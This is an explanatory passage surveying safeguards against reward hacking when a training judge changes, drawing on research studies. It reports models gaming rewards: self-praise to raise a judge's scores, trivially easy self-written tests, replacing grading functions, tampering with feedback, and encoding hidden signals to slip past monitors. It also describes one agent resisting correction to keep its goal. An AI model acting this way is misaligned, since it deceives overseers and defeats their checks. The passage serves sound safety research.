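A developer can prevent unannounced changes to a judge by running a private copy of it. Developers who retrain the judge themselves need other safeguards. Some make the reward harder to exploit, some limit what a policy learns from a flawed reward, and the rest are rules about who may change the reward and when to undo a change.

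### Limits on how far the policy moves

The KL penalty slows exploitation without correcting the reward model's errors, and Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping early.

A KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving far from the model it started from, can fail badly if the reward model's rarest errors are large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if very large errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Suppose the reward model overrates one worthless answer by 10,000 points, and the policy raises that answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred. The average reward rises by about 100 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, because the policy behaves as before 99% of the time. The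 reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, which are less dangerous, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed ones.

With a dynamic reward, developers also have to choose a reference model for each round. If the reward stays the same and each round's policy becomes the next reference, three rounds with a penalty strength of 0.3 lead to the same ideal policy as one round with a strength of 0.1. In practice, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that weakening the penalty step by step worked better than keeping it fixed. Resetting the reference to the latest policy worked better still, perhaps because it kept the policy near answers that the reward model had already scored well. Resetting can hide slow drift, so developers who do it should also keep recording the policy's distance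 from the original model.

### Several judges instead of one

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so an answer has to score well on more than one of them. The result can depend on how the scores are combined.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Exploits judge 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
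| Exploits all three | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The answer that exploits judge 1 still wins if answers are ranked by their average score, but not if they are ranked by their lowest. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this worst-case rule and an alternative that subtracts a penalty when the judges disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that such cautious rules can substantially reduce overoptimisation, especially when the training labels are noisy.

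No rule for combining scores helps with the last row. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles beat single reward models and generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, not just separate fine-tuning runs. Even then, policies found answers that every member overrated. Zhou's three-family panel had the same weakness, as did RLER's pooled votes to a lesser extent. Refitting every member on the same policy's answers probably makes their errors more alike, so an ensemble may offer less protection in later rounds than in the first.

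### External anchors

A check outside the feedback loop can catch errors that judges share. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment, such as a terminal or a web page, will respond to an agent's action. A language model judged each prediction on five criteria. The predicting model learned to raise its scores by inserting praise for itself into its predictions, such as a note that the operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated".

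The Qwen team responded in part with a rule-based verifier, a program that checked predictions for some tasks and awarded either 0 or 25 points. The judge's rubric awarded between 5 and 25. The team combined the rubric and the verifier in a ratio of nine to one. It also told the judge to require exact matches where an output was predictable, and hid the policy's reasoning from the judge.

The team reports that this combination trained stably, but the verifier's small share limits what it can do alone. If the ratio is a weighted average, a response that fails a check loses 2.5 points, and self-praise that raised the judge's average mark by 0.6 on its five-point scale would more than make up for that. The other two measures were probably responsible for much of the stability.

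Relying more on the real output does not always improve training. When the team had the judge choose whichever of two predictions was closer to the real output, training was slow and noisy because the judge's choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible. Programs also cannot check many of the behaviours that developers care about, such as tact or respect for a user's autonomy. J-Zero's preference pairs offer a partial substitute for such checks, although the designated winner is not guaranteed to be better.

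### Repairing a judge as it drifts

A judge can become less accurate when the cases it sees change, even if the judge itself stays the same. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting a judge's instructions could restore its agreement with people. The judge scored 500 chatbot turns from online shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations.

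A judge tuned closely to recent cases may be poorly prepared for new ones. All twelve set-ups lost some of their advantage over a judge with its original instructions at the change. All finished ahead of that judge, but most did not fully regain their earlier advantage. In one set-up, which rewrote only the rubric, the judge's error was 58% below that of the judge with its original instructions before the change, 12% above it just after, and 25% below it at the end.

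With the rubric method, rewriting the instructions whenever recent errors passed a threshold gave an average error of 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.53 for rewriting them on a fixed schedule.

These results are optimistic for a dynamic reward, because the judge received a human score for every turn immediately and nobody was training the chatbot to exploit it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) covers the harder case. Its method, Dynalize, adds penalties to a preference reward model as new bad habits appear during training. In creative writing, for example, it began to penalise "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" at step 10. On new prompts, the penalised habits were less common than after training on the reward model alone, but a system like this can only penalise habits it detects. Dynalize also had to restore some penalties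 it had dropped, so removing a penalty once a habit fades can be premature.

### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

If an agent's action can corrupt the feedback on that action, training may reinforce the corruption. The counterfactual rewards and current-reward agents described earlier remove the incentive to corrupt feedback in theory. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to remove it that works with ordinary training algorithms.

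Suppose honest work deserves an approval score of 1 and pressing a certain button deserves 0, but pressing it adds 5 to the next score the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 5 for pressing, so training favours the button. A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns only from feedback on the other. If it presses the button half the time, that feedback averages 3.5 for working and 2.5 for pressing. The button adds 2.5 to both averages, so honest work still scores one point higher.

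The researchers tested this in a three-dimensional game about collecting apples. The distance between two movable blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its score by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
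| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

A second version of decoupled approval, based on Q-learning, tampered in 12% of episodes. Rewarding each action by a supervisor's approval and ignoring later rewards produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. Agents trained this way still tampered when they happened to pass the blocks, but they did not detour to reach them.

The proof that decoupling works assumes that tampering shifts all feedback by the same amount. This assumption fits a faulty measuring device better than a biased judge. If training on a policy's answers leads the next judge to overrate flattery, flattery will score too highly whichever answer the policy asks about, and decoupling won't help. The supervisor also has to foresee an action's consequences. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, which real developers don't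 have.

### Short horizons with human approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans that take several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get. Their method, from Google DeepMind, changes what each action earns:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval of the action's likely effects

The overseer predicts whether the action will be useful and never looks at how it turned out. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

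MONA would not reward an answer for making a later judge more lenient, even if one training episode covered several judges.

In one of the experiments, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured reward was high even though its code was bad. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on tests the model had not written.

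In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor missed it. The model described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

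The hidden signals came back when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on outcomes. They let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval score. The model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Developers would therefore lose the protection if they replaced the overseer's prediction with measured results, which are tempting to use because they are easy to obtain and objective.

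MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits, such as flattery or code that hard-codes the expected results. An agent could still mislead the overseer about a plan. And since the overseer must understand the purpose of each step, MONA may rule out good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and advised improving the detection of reward hacking in those systems first.

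### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

If developers can't prevent an exploit, they can try to stop the model from learning it. *Steering RL Training* compared ways to do this by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems. The grader called a function named in the prompt, and a loophole let the model replace that function with its own. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of answers. After training without safeguards, it cheated successfully in 79% of answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway.

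The project tried penalising answers that a detector flagged and, separately, leaving them out of the training update. It ran each version three times.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 79% reward hacking |
| Penalty, perfect detector | about 0% |
| Discarding, perfect detector | 0.9% |
| Penalty, detector with 10% of its labels flipped | 15% on average; one run learned to cheat |
| Penalty, detector reading the model's internal activity | 0% |
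| Discarding, same internal detector | one run learned to cheat |
| Penalty, language model as detector | less cheating, but worse coding |
| Discarding, language model as detector | two of three runs learned to cheat, and coding was worse |
| Inoculation prompting | anything from little cheating to almost constant cheating |

When the detector was perfect, the models coded better than a model trained without the loophole. With a detector that was 70% accurate, penalties again prevented more cheating than discarding did, but they reduced coding performance more because they also punished honest answers that the detector had flagged by mistake.

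Discarding answers flagged as cheating has a weakness even when the detector is perfect. It removed the successful cheats but kept correct answers that had also replaced the grading function, so the habit of replacing the function continued to grow. A poor detector can also discard so many answers that the few cheats it misses dominate the rest.

The size of the penalty explains the run that failed with the 90% detector. Every answer in the right format earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and the penalty was 3. If the detector caught 90% of cheats, a cheat earned on average

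0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Cheating still earned more on average than the 0.5 for an honest failure, so training favoured it. To remove that incentive, the penalty has to exceed the bonus divided by the share of cheats caught. Here that is 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3. If the detector caught only half of the cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 6, and every honest answer flagged by mistake would lose that much too.

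*HACKTRACE* (2026) also found that penalties suppressed cheating only when they were strong. After plain reinforcement learning, 95.9% of the passing solutions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were cheats, compared with 4.0% after training with a strong penalty. But a model learned to evade a penalty based on word statistics.

The main danger of training against a detector is that the model learns to evade it. Uesato and colleagues built a detector that caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not been trained on. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector flagged it. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. In *Steering RL Training*, detectors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy during runs in which models learned to cheat, though there were too few such runs to say why. Developers should therefore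 keep at least one detector out of the reward to measure independently how much cheating remains.

Filtering has to start before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to number puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed a test the solver could edit. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions kept were cheats. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters did not learn to cheat when it went straight into reinforcement learning, but when it was fine-tuned on this data first, it ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. A Llama model of similar size never learned to cheat. The filter failed because it used the same test that the cheats had beaten. A dynamic reward system has the same flaw if it fills its training data with answers that its own judge scored highly.

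### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting is meant to change what a model learns from cheating during training, on the assumption that some cheating will happen. If the training prompt allows the exploit, cheating counts as following instructions, which should give the model less reason to become generally dishonest. Developers remove the prompt before release. The method limited the spread of misconduct in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment.

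Inoculation prompting is a poor way to stop the cheating itself. In *Steering RL Training*, the inoculation prompt that best limited cheating after training also harmed coding performance the most. Developers also need some idea of the exploit to write a prompt that allows it, and a changing judge may create new exploits.

Inoculation prompting may also hide misconduct rather than remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the inoculation prompt was used again in testing, the inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time.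 Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

Those models learned from text that others had written, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which seems to be safer. When given the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own false answers to trivia questions, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. After training on its own answers, it also no longer gave misaligned answers to related or opposite prompts. But in a similar test with Qwen3-32B, training on the model's own answers did not substantially help.

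Later variants also trigger the bad behaviour by accident. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied the behaviour to an invented word, but a prompt that merely mentioned quarantine raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and found substantially fewer accidental triggers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples by how they were evaluated, so that developers can later ask for the behaviour that stronger oversight would reward. Two small experiments support this method so far.

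Ordinary safety training can hide problems in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 25% when prompts asked it to answer in a code template. Tests after a judge update should therefore include prompts that resemble the training tasks.

### Restricting the direction of training

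Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, look for signs of cheating in a model's parameter updates. They compared the main direction in which training had moved the parameters by step 20 with the main direction by step 80. When the model did not learn to cheat, the similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. When it did, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and close to zero in some layers.

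A safeguard built on this difference first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the few directions in which its parameters move most. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each update that lies along those directions. The table shows the true reward of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
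|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Best rival method | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The restricted models matched or beat the others at their peak and then kept most of what they had learned. But the paper claims only that the method delays cheating. Versions with five or ten directions resisted cheating for about 200 steps. Based on the batch sizes given, two passes through the training data take roughly 190 steps. The version with one direction resisted for all 400 steps but had less freedom to learn.

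The method also needs clean examples of the intended behaviour, and the trusted directions that help at the start of training may not suit the policy after it has changed. Deng and colleagues report promising early results from updating these directions during training. This would again raise the question of whether the policy can influence the update.

### Should a model approve its own updates?

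*Consent-Based RL*, an online post, makes the more speculative suggestion that a model should review its behaviour in each training attempt before developers reinforce that behaviour. For example, a delivery robot that took a shortcut over a pavement and hit pedestrians could refuse to have this reinforced, even though it had scored well for speed.

To stop the reviewer's standards from slipping, the post proposes using a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning as the reviewer. Frozen copies from later in training would review the same attempts. If the copies disagreed, a person would look at the attempt and try to find out what had changed between them.

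The proposal is circular because it assumes that the first model's values are good enough to judge its successors, but whether training gives models good values is still in question. A model with a bad goal could approve updates that preserve that goal and reject updates that would correct it. Everitt and colleagues' rock-collecting agent avoided correction to preserve its goal.

Freezing the reviewer keeps its judgments from drifting, but the model being trained can still exploit it. According to one reply to the post, the scheme is ordinary reinforcement learning with an added judge that can veto an answer, so the policy learns to look good to that judge. Another reply says this would probably matter more for language models than for robots, because text offers many more ways to influence a reader. The frozen copy may also lack the knowledge to recognise some harms. In the post's example,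 it sees a robot hit a box but can't tell that a person is inside. A later copy might recognise the danger, but its training might also have taught it not to object.

Developers could still treat a model's objection as a reason for a person to investigate, as long as it can never block a correction. A bad reviewer might then waste some time or miss a problem, but it couldn't protect its own goals. The post also suggests testing whether models are good reviewers by asking one to predict which traits a set of training attempts would strengthen, then training on those attempts and checking the prediction. No results are available yet.

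### Written standards and the people who apply them

If the judge keeps changing, developers need something stable to compare it with, and a published specification is one candidate. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes a document used in training that explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

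A policy can't change a written specification by producing answers, and developers can check each new judge against the same text. But in a dynamic system the judge often interprets that text, and its reading of a word like "helpful" could drift even if the wording stays the same. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. That may suit the model, but broad values are harder to check than narrow rules. A specification is a better safeguard if it comes with a fixed set of difficult cases and people's verdicts on them.

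People can also approve each change to the reward. One person could read all 40 revisions of Kim and colleagues' rubric, but could hardly review the roughly 300 updates to Asghari and colleagues' reward model. With that many updates, people could realistically approve only the update procedure and its limits. The value of approval also depends on which evidence the reviewers take into account, as OpenAI's release of the April 2025 GPT-4o update showed.

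Saved copies made that mistake reversible. Restoring an earlier policy also removes habits that might persist if only the judge were improved. The earlier judge has to be restored too, or the current one will train the same habits back into the model. Restoring a model does not undo its past effects on users.

To know when to revert to an earlier version, developers need test cases that the model never influenced. Large samples matter because if a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. Developers should also avoid using the same test set to choose between many versions, since that gradually turns the test into a target. Shafayat and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking a few known answers, which carries a little of this risk.

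Outside reviewers can check evidence that a company has reasons to interpret favorably. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

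Good results from the safeguards above therefore give limited assurance, even at a company that tests its models extensively. These results also become less informative as models improve, because METR agreed mainly on the basis of a limit on the models' ability, and that limit will not last.

### A checklist for one judge update

The following procedure combines the safeguards that have the most support. The numbers are invented, and a real project would set its own.

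1. Save the current policy and judge, along with the original reference model. Fix the version of the written specification, the test cases and the stopping rules before anyone sees new results.
2. Collect 1,000 pairs of answers from the current policy. Have people choose the better answer in each without seeing the judge's scores, and keep 500 pairs out of training.
3. Train the new judge, then compare it with the old one on those 500 pairs and on 2,000 older pairs that this policy never influenced. Suppose agreement with people rises from 68% to 77% on the new pairs and stays at 80% on the older ones. The new judge passes. A clear drop on the older pairs would be a reason to reject it.
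4. Ask someone who did not build the judge to read any changes to the rubric and a sample of the cases on which the two judges disagree. That person decides whether the update goes ahead.
5. Train the policy briefly against the new judge, starting from the saved copy. Record how far it moves from the original model as well as from the last version.
6. Have both judges score 500 answers from the old policy and 500 from the new one. Have people score the same answers without knowing which policy wrote them.
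7. Test the new policy for known exploits, with some prompts that resemble the training tasks and some cases in which the grader and the user want different things. Use at least one detector that played no part in training.

Suppose step 6 gives these average scores out of ten.

| Scored by | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| New judge | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| People | 6.1 | 6.0 |

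A developer who tracked only the current judge's score would see it rise from 6.0 to 7.4. Of that rise, 0.8 points come from the new judge scoring the same old answers higher, which may be harmless because training depends on differences between scores. The other 0.6 points come from the new judge scoring the updated policy's answers higher than the old ones, an improvement that doesn't appear in people's scores. If individual scores typically vary by 1.5 points, the change in people's scores is uncertain by about 0.2 points either way, so a true gain of 0.6 is very unlikely.

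The developer should stop here, restore the saved policy and judge, and read the answers that the new judge scored much higher than people did. The developer should do the same if a new serious failure appears in step 7, even if people's scores have risen. If people's scores rise and no such failure appears, the new versions become the saved copies for the next round. After two failed rounds in a row, it makes sense to stop updating the judge until someone has found the cause.
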